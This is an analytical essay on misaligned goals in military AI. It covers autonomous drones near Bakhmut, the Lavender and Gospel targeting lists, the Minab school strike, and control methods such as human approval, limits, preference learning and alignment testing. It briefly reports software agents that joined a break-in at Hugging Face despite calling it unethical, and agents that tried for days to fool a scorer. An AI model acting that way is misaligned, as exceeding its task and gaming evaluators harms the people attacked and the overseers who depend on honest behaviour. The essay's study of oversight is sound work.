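The quadcopters took about ten minutes to fly three to five kilometres to a chosen part of the front near Bakhmut, then switched to a mode their makers called "Terminator". Their task was to search the area and destroy whatever their recognition software found. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Afterwards they sent piloted drones to look and found several dead soldiers and one wrecked truck.

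No video of the attack exists. Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine* that Kokhanovskyy wasn't present, that nobody has independently checked his account and that the army did not comment. The date is also uncertain, because Glavcom places the test two years before the report but also during Ukraine's counter-offensive, which took place in 2023.

If the account is right, the users got roughly what they wanted. Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." An indiscriminate weapon does not conflict with the goals of users who want everything in an area dead.

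Ukraine's laws and commanders presumably require something narrower, which spares soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. An instruction to attack whatever the software recognises includes no such exception unless someone trained the software to make it. If the area held only soldiers who were still fighting, the test couldn't have revealed this gap, just as the flaw in the crude ship's gun doesn't show until a friendly jet flies past.

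The inspection afterwards couldn't reveal much either. It found bodies and a truck, but Glavcom doesn't report which of the ten drones caused which result. Some of the drones may have crashed, found nothing or attacked a tree stump.

Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said this was why nobody had used the technology on a large scale. If the ban already applied at the time of the test, the people who launched the drones, rather than the drones themselves, went against the ministry's wishes. Kokhanovskyy added that officials and manufacturers were discussing whether to relax the ban. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment was not involved in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control and takes great care to avoid civilian deaths.

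### How a count becomes the goal

An armed force can also pursue the wrong objective even when people approve every strike. The usual precedent is the American war in Vietnam, which had no steady front line whose movement could show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them, so his headquarters measured progress by counting bodies.

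The body count was a proxy for progress in the war, and officers' reputations came to depend on it. A unit could raise its count by killing more enemy soldiers, but also by guessing high or recording dead villagers as guerrillas. Even if headquarters didn't want false reports, it encouraged them by rewarding high numbers it had no good way to check. This was suboptimisation on the scale of a whole war, because a unit could raise its count while making the population more hostile.

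Software adds a difficulty because it can generate the items a headquarters counts. Csernatoni (2026), in *The Fog of AI War*, writes that Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends buildings and other infrastructure to attack, produced 200 recommendations in under two weeks, whereas human officers might previously have produced 50 in a year. By those figures, Gospel worked at least a hundred times faster.

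One possible reason Gospel produced targets faster than the officers is that Gaza had always held hundreds of valid targets and the officers were too slow to find them. Another is that Gospel selected targets on weaker evidence than the officers did. Either could produce the same rate.

A second Israeli system, Lavender, reportedly used surveillance data to score tens of thousands of Palestinian men on how likely each was to be a militant. Csernatoni cites reports that analysts spent an average of 20 seconds on each recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male. These claims came from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists in 2024. The Israeli military denied at the time that it used artificial intelligence to identify militants, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

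An invented example shows why the cut-off score matters in a system like the one the officers described. Suppose a high cut-off puts 4,000 men on the list, of whom 3,600 are fighters, and a lower one puts 12,000 on it, of whom 4,500 are fighters. Lowering the cut-off triples the length of the list but finds only 25% more fighters, and the number of men wrongly listed rises from 400 to 7,500. An office that judged itself by the number of names it produced would still count the change as an improvement.

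Reviewing 12,000 names takes 67 hours at 20 seconds each and 2,000 hours at ten minutes each, so the short review makes the long list usable. But if all 12,000 names belong to men, checking that each target is male removes none of the 7,500 errors.

By all these accounts, people decided whether to attack, so Gospel and Lavender are not autonomous weapons. It also isn't clear that they were misaligned. If the officers wanted long lists and knew what the lists contained, the software did what they wanted. If they thought nearly everyone listed was a fighter, the list was a bad proxy for who was a fighter, and they didn't know it.

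### A thousand targets in a day

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

Staff prepared many of these targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges intelligence from many sources. In earlier conflicts, preparing a list of proposed targets could take hours. Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

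72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying an article in The Atlantic, reports that the Pentagon described the war mainly in figures, such as 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks. A count of targets is a proxy for what the strikes are meant to achieve, such as fewer Iranian missiles in the air, but an empty shed adds as much to the count as a loaded launcher.

It also discourages checking. Suppose that a planning staff has 250 working hours before an attack, and that one entry in 100 in its target database is out of date. A 15-minute check catches half of these errors and an hour-long check catches 90%. On average the results are:

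| Length of check | Targets checked | Valid targets struck | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1,000 | 990 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 250 | 247.5 | 0.25 |

The short check yields four times as many valid strikes and 20 times as many wrong ones. It is far better when measured by targets struck, a count that includes its five wrong strikes. It is also better for a commander who would accept one wrong strike in exchange for about 156 valid targets or fewer, but one who would give up 200 valid targets to avoid a wrong strike should want the long check. Few commanders write down such a number, so a staff that tries to maximize targets struck in effect chooses one for them.

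The published figures don't prove that anyone in Central Command pursued the count for its own sake. Militaries have good reason to strike quickly at the start of a war, before the enemy can move or fire its missiles. A press office may also publicize a number that had little influence on the planners.

### The school in Minab

Two of the missiles fired on the first day hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Early reports gave higher figures.

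According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike on the Iranian school to outdated intelligence. Central Command had drawn up the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound, but since about 2016 it had been separated from the compound by a barrier and had its own entrance.

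Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds officials' accounts of findings from the fuller, unreleased investigation. Satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch, painted walls and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Other staff reviewed the building in later years without updating that database. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that looked for civilians near targets, and no one from those teams reviewed this site.

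Some of Central Command's staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence. It didn't, though Zee News reports no evidence that it malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, although the staff were counting on Maven to identify them. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine old intelligence and flag inconsistencies.

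By the test for misalignment, Minab was mainly a case of mistaken perception, with the error in a database instead of a radar. Tomahawk cruise missiles don't select their own targets, and the two used here went where people had sent them. Those people's information about the building was ten years out of date. US officials say they would never deliberately attack civilians, so by their account the users would have rejected the result.

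The pace may explain why nobody corrected that picture in time. Officials told Bloomberg that it left less time to complete checks. But the analyst's note wasn't in the main database, so a longer search there wouldn't have found it. Someone would have had to look at recent images or ask a team that knew the area, and slower work would have made that more likely, though not certain.

The administration blamed Iran for the school strike until weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by early March an internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. In October a Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. Central Command's spokesman said the command regularly brings experts together to discuss reducing civilian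 harm and was holding such a meeting that week.

### The people who chose the numbers

People set nearly every important number in these cases. If the reporting on Lavender is right, Israeli officers decided the score that put a man on a list and how long a colleague looked at his name. American leaders ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, shortened the time available to finalise targets. People also decided to cut civilian-protection staff.

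Calling the resulting harm "misalignment" can make it sound as if a machine had developed its own ideas, and it gives everyone who approved a strike something else to blame. Csernatoni describes a related danger, that responsibility is spread so thinly among developers, data engineers, procurement officials and officers that it disappears. She compares the human in the loop in such cases to a signature on a document.

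In some cases this objection is correct. If an officer knew that a low cut-off would put thousands of civilians on a list and accepted that for the sake of speed, the list was what he wanted. The third condition of the test fails, and he chose to endanger those people. The same is true of a commander who understood the harm short checks would cause and ordered them anyway.

The objection fails where people chose an objective without foreseeing what it would lead to. They can still be answerable for that choice, just as an engineer is answerable for a bridge collapse he never wanted. Identifying the faulty objective also helps to find the person responsible. Investigators who learn that a cut-off was too low can question whoever set it and whoever approved it, but they have nobody to question if they are told only that the computer made an error.

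The UN-backed fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime because the United States had not adequately verified that its target was military. That finding concerns what people failed to check, regardless of what the software flagged. The White House rejected the finding.

However, an operator can be answerable without being liable to punishment. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that some lawyers think existing law already makes operators responsible for the weapons they deploy, including for the precautions they take beforehand, but he finds this hard to apply to a drone that operates out of contact. He notes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. He writes that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia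 case "selected a target category, not a victim."

### What only the records could settle

Wreckage can reveal a drone's parts and sometimes its code, and satellite images can show when a wall was built around a school. Reporters found both kinds of evidence before any government published an inquiry. Neither is enough to establish what goal a system was pursuing when it attacked.

For the Zaporizhzhia drone, an investigator would want a log of the objects its camera registered, the score it gave each one and the steering commands in its last few seconds. If the log showed that the drone had locked onto a propane tank with the wall in its way, poor flying caused the crash. If it had classified something on the wall as a tank, the cause was mistaken perception. If it had correctly identified people and steered toward them instead of the tanks, that would be much stronger evidence of misalignment,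 unless the operators wanted that. But a drone that transmits nothing and then explodes may leave no log. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that in jammed missions nobody can verify what a drone saw, even after the strike.

For a system like Lavender, the most useful record would be how often reviewers rejected a name. If a later audit found that 10% of the names were wrong, reviewers who had rejected one in 1,000 would have caught almost none of the errors. For Minab, records of who opened the target's file, for how long, and what Maven displayed would show whether the tempo mattered or the bad entry would have passed at any speed.

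One of the test's three conditions depends on what the commanders wanted, which even complete logs would not show. That evidence is in orders, planning documents and testimony, which usually only an official inquiry can compel people to produce. A defence bill in the US House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The Straits Times reports that officials have described the investigation as all but complete for several months. The 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on.

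## How commanders try to keep a weapon to their purpose

Armies had to keep subordinates to a purpose long before machines could select targets. A general can't foresee everything a captain will meet, and often can't reach him to change his orders once the fighting starts. The usual solution is to tell the captain what the operation is for.

### Orders that state a purpose

A good order gives a task and the reason for it, such as "hold the bridge until noon so that the supply column can cross." A captain given this order knows he can leave if the column is across by ten. If he finds the bridge destroyed but a ford intact upstream, he knows to hold the ford, although nobody mentioned one. Armies call this mission command, and it grew out of Prussian practice in the nineteenth century. The commander sets the goal, leaves most decisions about how to reach it to his subordinates, and expects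 them to depart from the plan when it stops serving the goal.

The order can be short because the captain can fill in what it leaves out. He has had the same training as the general, so he knows roughly how many men the general would risk to save an hour. He knows what the neighbouring units are trying to do, and he knows he mustn't clear the bridge by shooting at refugees. The general has watched the captain on exercises and has some idea of how far to trust his judgement.

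In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) starts from a model by the American military theorist John Boyd, in which people repeatedly observe, orient, decide and act. Johnson thinks the most important step is orientation, in which people use their culture, experience and knowledge of the situation to make sense of what they have observed. He argues that machines can't supply these. Popular versions of the model treat the loop as a race that the faster side wins, but speed is little help if a machine has misinterpreted its sensor data.

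Johnson accepts that automation is useful when information is good and judgements are fairly predictable, but war seldom meets those conditions because the enemy reacts. In his view, applying force safely depends on commanders' intentions, the rules of engagement and moral leadership, which call for human traits that machines lack. He therefore expects AI to make human judgement more important at every level of command.

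His article came out a few months before ChatGPT, and it applies better to a program that maximises a single score than to a language model. A language model can take the order about the bridge as its instruction and may well work out that a ford would do. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, took the view in 2026 that modern systems can follow stated intent and moral limits.

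The software agents that broke into Hugging Face are a problem for that view. Some of them wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and then joined it. They could describe the limits of their task, so Johnson's claim that machines can't grasp a purpose now looks too strong. But a commander also needs to know that a subordinate will act on the purpose under pressure. He has years of evidence about the captain, and much less about a model its makers may have retrained last month.

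### Unpredictable brilliance

Mission command also assumes that the general would recognise a good idea if the captain explained it. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, Simpson examines what happens when this is no longer true.

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the commentators. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Fan Hui, a professional player who was judging the match, at first thought the move was bad. He later said it had made all the earlier stones work together, and many came to see it as the move that won the game.

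Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance". It comes partly from practice on a scale that no person can match, since a later version of AlphaGo played 4.9 million games against itself. It also comes from AlphaGo's objective, which is to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin. It would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a large one. Simpson points out that this objective isn't especially important in Go but would matter greatly in real life. A general with the same objective would give up most of his army to raise his chance of winning by one percentage point.

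Simpson expects software that advises military headquarters to produce similar surprises, and thinks much of its value will lie in them, because an enemy won't foresee them. The commander won't foresee them either, so her software may recommend a plan with obvious risks and no benefit that she can see. She can reject the plan and defend her decision by the standards of her profession, but she may lose a decisive advantage. If she accepts it, she is accountable for a plan she couldn't assess.

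If the software recommends 100 surprising plans, of which 40 are brilliant and 60 are serious mistakes, a commander who approves only plans she understands avoids all the mistakes but loses all the brilliant plans. She could run each plan through a simulator, but a plan that exploits a flaw in the simulator would look brilliant too, as Eurisko's crews of 101 did under the Traveller rules.

Simpson is writing about advice, which a person can still reject. The problem is worse with an autonomous weapon, because the commander has to approve the weapon's methods before it has selected them.

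The problem doesn't arise in Go because its rules are complete. AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shock, but it was legal, and no legal move can harm anyone outside the game. A commander could let a weapon surprise her as freely if she had a complete list of what it must not do. Nobody has such a list, so armed forces combine several partial methods.

### What each method can do

The table shows how far five methods can close the four routes by which goals diverge, provided each method works as intended.

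| Method | Poor proxy | Unrestricted means | Wrongly learned goal | Priorities change after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on action | No | Yes, for harms someone listed | Reduces the harm | No |
| Limits of time, area and target type | Reduce the harm | Reduce the harm | Keep the weapon closer to conditions it was tested in | Shorten the period of risk |
| Human approval of each strike | Yes, if the operator can foresee the result | Yes, if he can foresee the result | Yes, if he can foresee the result | Yes, while the radio works |
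| Preferences learned from people | Improve the proxy | Yes, if people compared the means | Can add new errors | No |
| Testing before use | Finds some errors | Finds some errors | Finds some errors, if testers vary the right conditions | No |

### Constraints and limits

A constraint doesn't improve a poor proxy, because the weapon still ranks the allowed actions by the same objective. Some constraints are much more reliable than others, depending on what the weapon has to detect to obey them. A gun only has to measure which way it is pointing to obey a ban on firing to starboard, but a drone has to recognise ambulances to obey a ban on attacking them. If it recognises 98% of ambulances and encounters 50 during a campaign, there is a 64% chance that it will fail to recognise at least one. An enemy who learns about the ban can also park his launchers beside ambulances.

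Time limits help when priorities change because they work even when nobody can reach the weapon. If important changes happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). With one change every four hours on average, the chance is 8% for a drone that flies for 20 minutes and 46% for one that searches for two and a half hours.

Limits on area work similarly. Halving the radius of a drone's search area cuts the area by three-quarters, and cuts the number of buses and clinics the drone might mistake for targets by roughly as much. The smaller area also contains fewer real targets, and an enemy who knows the boundary can stay outside it.

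Commanders can also limit the type of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). One argument for this limit is that soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender, while a radar is a military object whatever it is doing.

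Evidence that limits work comes mostly from arithmetic like this and from accidents that a limit would have prevented, such as the shooting aboard the Iwo Jima. Whether a limit works also depends on the people who set it. The drones in the reported test near Bakhmut had a limited search area, but their maker expected everything in that area to die.

### Approval of each strike

When an operator has to approve all strikes, the weapon can only propose them. The operator can reject a proposal for a reason that nobody wrote down or that arose five minutes ago. Requiring approval works only with a radio link, enough operators, and enough time for them to decide.

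Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* defends the present arrangements, in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike, and a commander decides. US Army doctrine also gives commanders final approval over targeting. Commanders therefore have the authority to stop a strike, but they may not know enough to use it. People also carried out the Minab strike, and none of them corrected the entry for the school.

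In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use a machine's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

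If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make an operator worse at catching errors than no course. It is far from certain that they would, because the participants were members of the public who didn't need military training, and no lives were at stake. The experiment is better evidence that reliance on a machine varies with knowledge than of how often a trained crew would accept a bad recommendation.

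Real crews also get little practice at disagreeing with good software, because it is rarely wrong. An operator who reviews 20 proposals a day from software that errs once in 1,000 will see a mistake about once every 50 days. An error rate of one in ten would keep him alert by showing him two mistakes a day, but nobody would want to field software that unreliable. Patriot crews had a similar problem. Testers can help by planting false proposals in the operator's queue and measuring how many he rejects, as long as he can't tell them from real ones.

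Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* focuses on whether the people who work with AI systems can exercise the judgement that lawful use requires. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that the US military has unrealistic assumptions about how people will think alongside advanced AI. It discusses the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs, and the dishonest ways they may cope with it. An officer who believes that he checks every strike but spends 20 seconds on each would feel that discomfort, and could either slow down or persuade himself that 20 seconds is enough.

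### Intentions or behaviour

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz objects to relying on approval for a different reason. In *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War* (2026), he argues that having a person in the loop is an illusion of control, because we don't understand how the systems that person oversees work. An operator who approves a machine's proposal may not know what the machine is trying to achieve. Maoz calls the difference between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand an "intention gap". He wants more research on interpretability, the effort to work out from a network's internal numbers what it is computing.

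Suppose a drone proposes to bomb an ammunition store. The operator sees the store, knows it is a lawful target and approves. If the drone chose the store because the blast would also damage a hospital's generator, and it earns points for damaging infrastructure, the operator has approved a strike he would have rejected had he known why the drone chose it.

The opposing view is that armed forces should measure a system's behaviour rather than its "intention", a misleading word for what happens inside a statistical system. An officer who launches a Tomahawk should know how accurate it is and when it fails, but she isn't expected to understand its guidance algorithm. On this view, developers should break targeting software into parts and measure the error rate of each under realistic conditions. One part might only check whether the imagery of a target is out of date, which could have flagged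 the school in Minab. An AI system would have to outperform the existing human process before anyone used it, and people would be accountable for deploying a system whose weaknesses they knew.

Interpretability research is compatible with this view, since researchers can study a mechanism without believing it has a mind. The disagreement is about whether an operator's approval is worth much if he doesn't know why the machine proposed what it did.

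I think whether an operator needs to know a weapon's reasons depends on what he can see for himself. If a drone proposes to attack a single tank in an empty field, he can judge the result without knowing the drone's reasons. He can't do this with a 40-step plan that affects a whole province, so he needs the reasons. Maoz's objection is strongest for such plans, especially when they are brilliant in ways the commander couldn't have predicted, because he can't see why they would work.

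Measuring behaviour has the opposite weakness. It gives reliable answers only about the conditions that testers tried. More tests of the same kind would never show whether a drone recognises friendly tanks by their markings or their direction, but looking inside the network might suggest which test to run next. A system may also behave differently when it has signs that someone is scoring it; the Hugging Face agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist.

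### Learning what people prefer

Instead of writing an objective by hand, engineers can infer one from people's choices. They show officers pairs of outcomes, ask which is better, and fit a score r that predicts the answers. A common model gives the probability that an officer prefers outcome A to outcome B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If a fraction p of officers prefers A to B, the gap in score between A and B is ln(p / (1 − p)). Scores based on these preferences can be a much better proxy than a speed threshold, because officers can recognise a bad result they would never have thought to write a rule against.

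However, the model measures how consistently people agree, not how much is at stake. Suppose 99% of officers would rather lose one drone than two, which gives a score gap of 4.6. Only 80% would wait ten minutes for patients to leave a clinic before striking the launcher next to it, because some worry that the launcher will move. That gives a gap of 1.4. A weapon that added these scores would strike beside the clinic at once to save a single drone. Engineers can reduce the problem by asking officers to compare the two losses directly, but they first have to realise that the comparison matters.

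DARPA launched its In the Moment programme in 2022 to study decisions with no agreed right answer. Its main example is battlefield triage, where good medics may disagree about whom to treat first. Researchers describe how a trusted person tends to make such decisions, build software that tries to decide the same way, and measure how well the two match. DARPA wants to know whether people will delegate more to software that decides the way they do.

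Software that closely matches a trusted officer would be easier for him to predict, but it would also copy his mistakes. It would be unlikely to find anything like Move 37, since he wouldn't have found it either. People's willingness to delegate is weak evidence that they should, since many of Horowitz and Kahn's participants trusted the machine too much.

### Testing for alignment

Before anyone uses a weapon, testers can look for every kind of misalignment except those caused by later changes in priorities. But there are too many situations to test them all. If ten conditions matter, such as weather, light and the direction of traffic, and each can take four values, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Ten thousand tests would cover less than 1% of them.

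Many flaws appear when just two conditions coincide. There are 720 possible pairs of values, and each test covers 45 of them, so a well-designed set of a few dozen tests can cover them all. The drone that attacks friendly tanks driving home has such a flaw, which appears whenever a tank is friendly and approaching the base. Testers would find it quickly if direction were on their list. A flaw that appears only when five particular conditions coincide is much harder to find, because covering every such combination would take at least 1,024 tests.

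The Pentagon grades new systems on a nine-step technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles to proven use in the field. A weapon could reach the top of that scale by reliably doing what its designers built it to do, even if they had chosen the wrong objective. Proposed "alignment readiness" tests would separately check whether the weapon ranks its possible actions as its commander would.

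Examiners could run such a test by showing officers pairs of actions and counting how often the weapon ranks a pair in the opposite order. But a high average level of agreement would not be enough. Suppose a weapon scores 199 in every 200 actions as its officers would, and greatly overrates the other one. If it picks the highest-scoring of 300 possible actions, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them is overrated, and the weapon will probably choose it. Examiners would therefore need to look hardest at the actions the weapon scores highest.

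Such a test needs staff and follow-up, and the Pentagon is short of both. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

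Auditors found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete by April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In February the office responsible had filled three of its ten positions for this work, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

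### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wikipedia's *Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* points out that this is a standard for weapons to meet rather than a ban on weapons that select their own targets. An operator doesn't have to approve each strike, because commanders can exercise their judgment earlier, for example by deciding where and when to launch the weapon.

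The directive relies mostly on testing and limits. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that its procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, let people stop them, and resist enemy manipulation. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt, according to MilitarySpot. The exemptions include operator-supervised guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against sudden or heavy attacks, so a weapon like the Phalanx doesn't need this review.

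Other governments use broad terms too. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, notes that British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Officials might disagree about whether an operator with 20 seconds and a blurred image meets these standards.

In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy by 3 September and review it every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the order as reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements. Gallego feared that a rushed revision would cut testing and lead to friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

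By the end of September, the Pentagon had not published a new version of its 2023 rules on autonomous weapons, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. Meanwhile, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

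In April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In current systems, the doctrine says, a human initiates actions. It suggests that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present practice, so the statement doesn't contradict what the doctrine says about future systems.

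### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In September 2026 they met in Geneva to negotiate draft rules. On the last day the United States and Russia spent about 15 hours pressing for changes, according to Adevărul, citing The Washington Post. The final text no longer required people to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that negotiators also removed requirements for weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably".

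The convention's review conference followed in November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and any one country can block a decision because the convention works by consensus (according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). In a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed negotiations.

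The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, A News reports. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It wants the eventual rules to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

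The experts will have to decide what "unpredictable" means. A rule requiring a weapon's every move to be predictable would exclude the surprising tactics that Simpson expects to be very valuable. Armed forces would more easily accept a rule requiring only its effects to be predictable. A drone could then take a route to a missile launcher that no pilot would have chosen, as long as its commander could say beforehand what it might destroy and who might be hurt.
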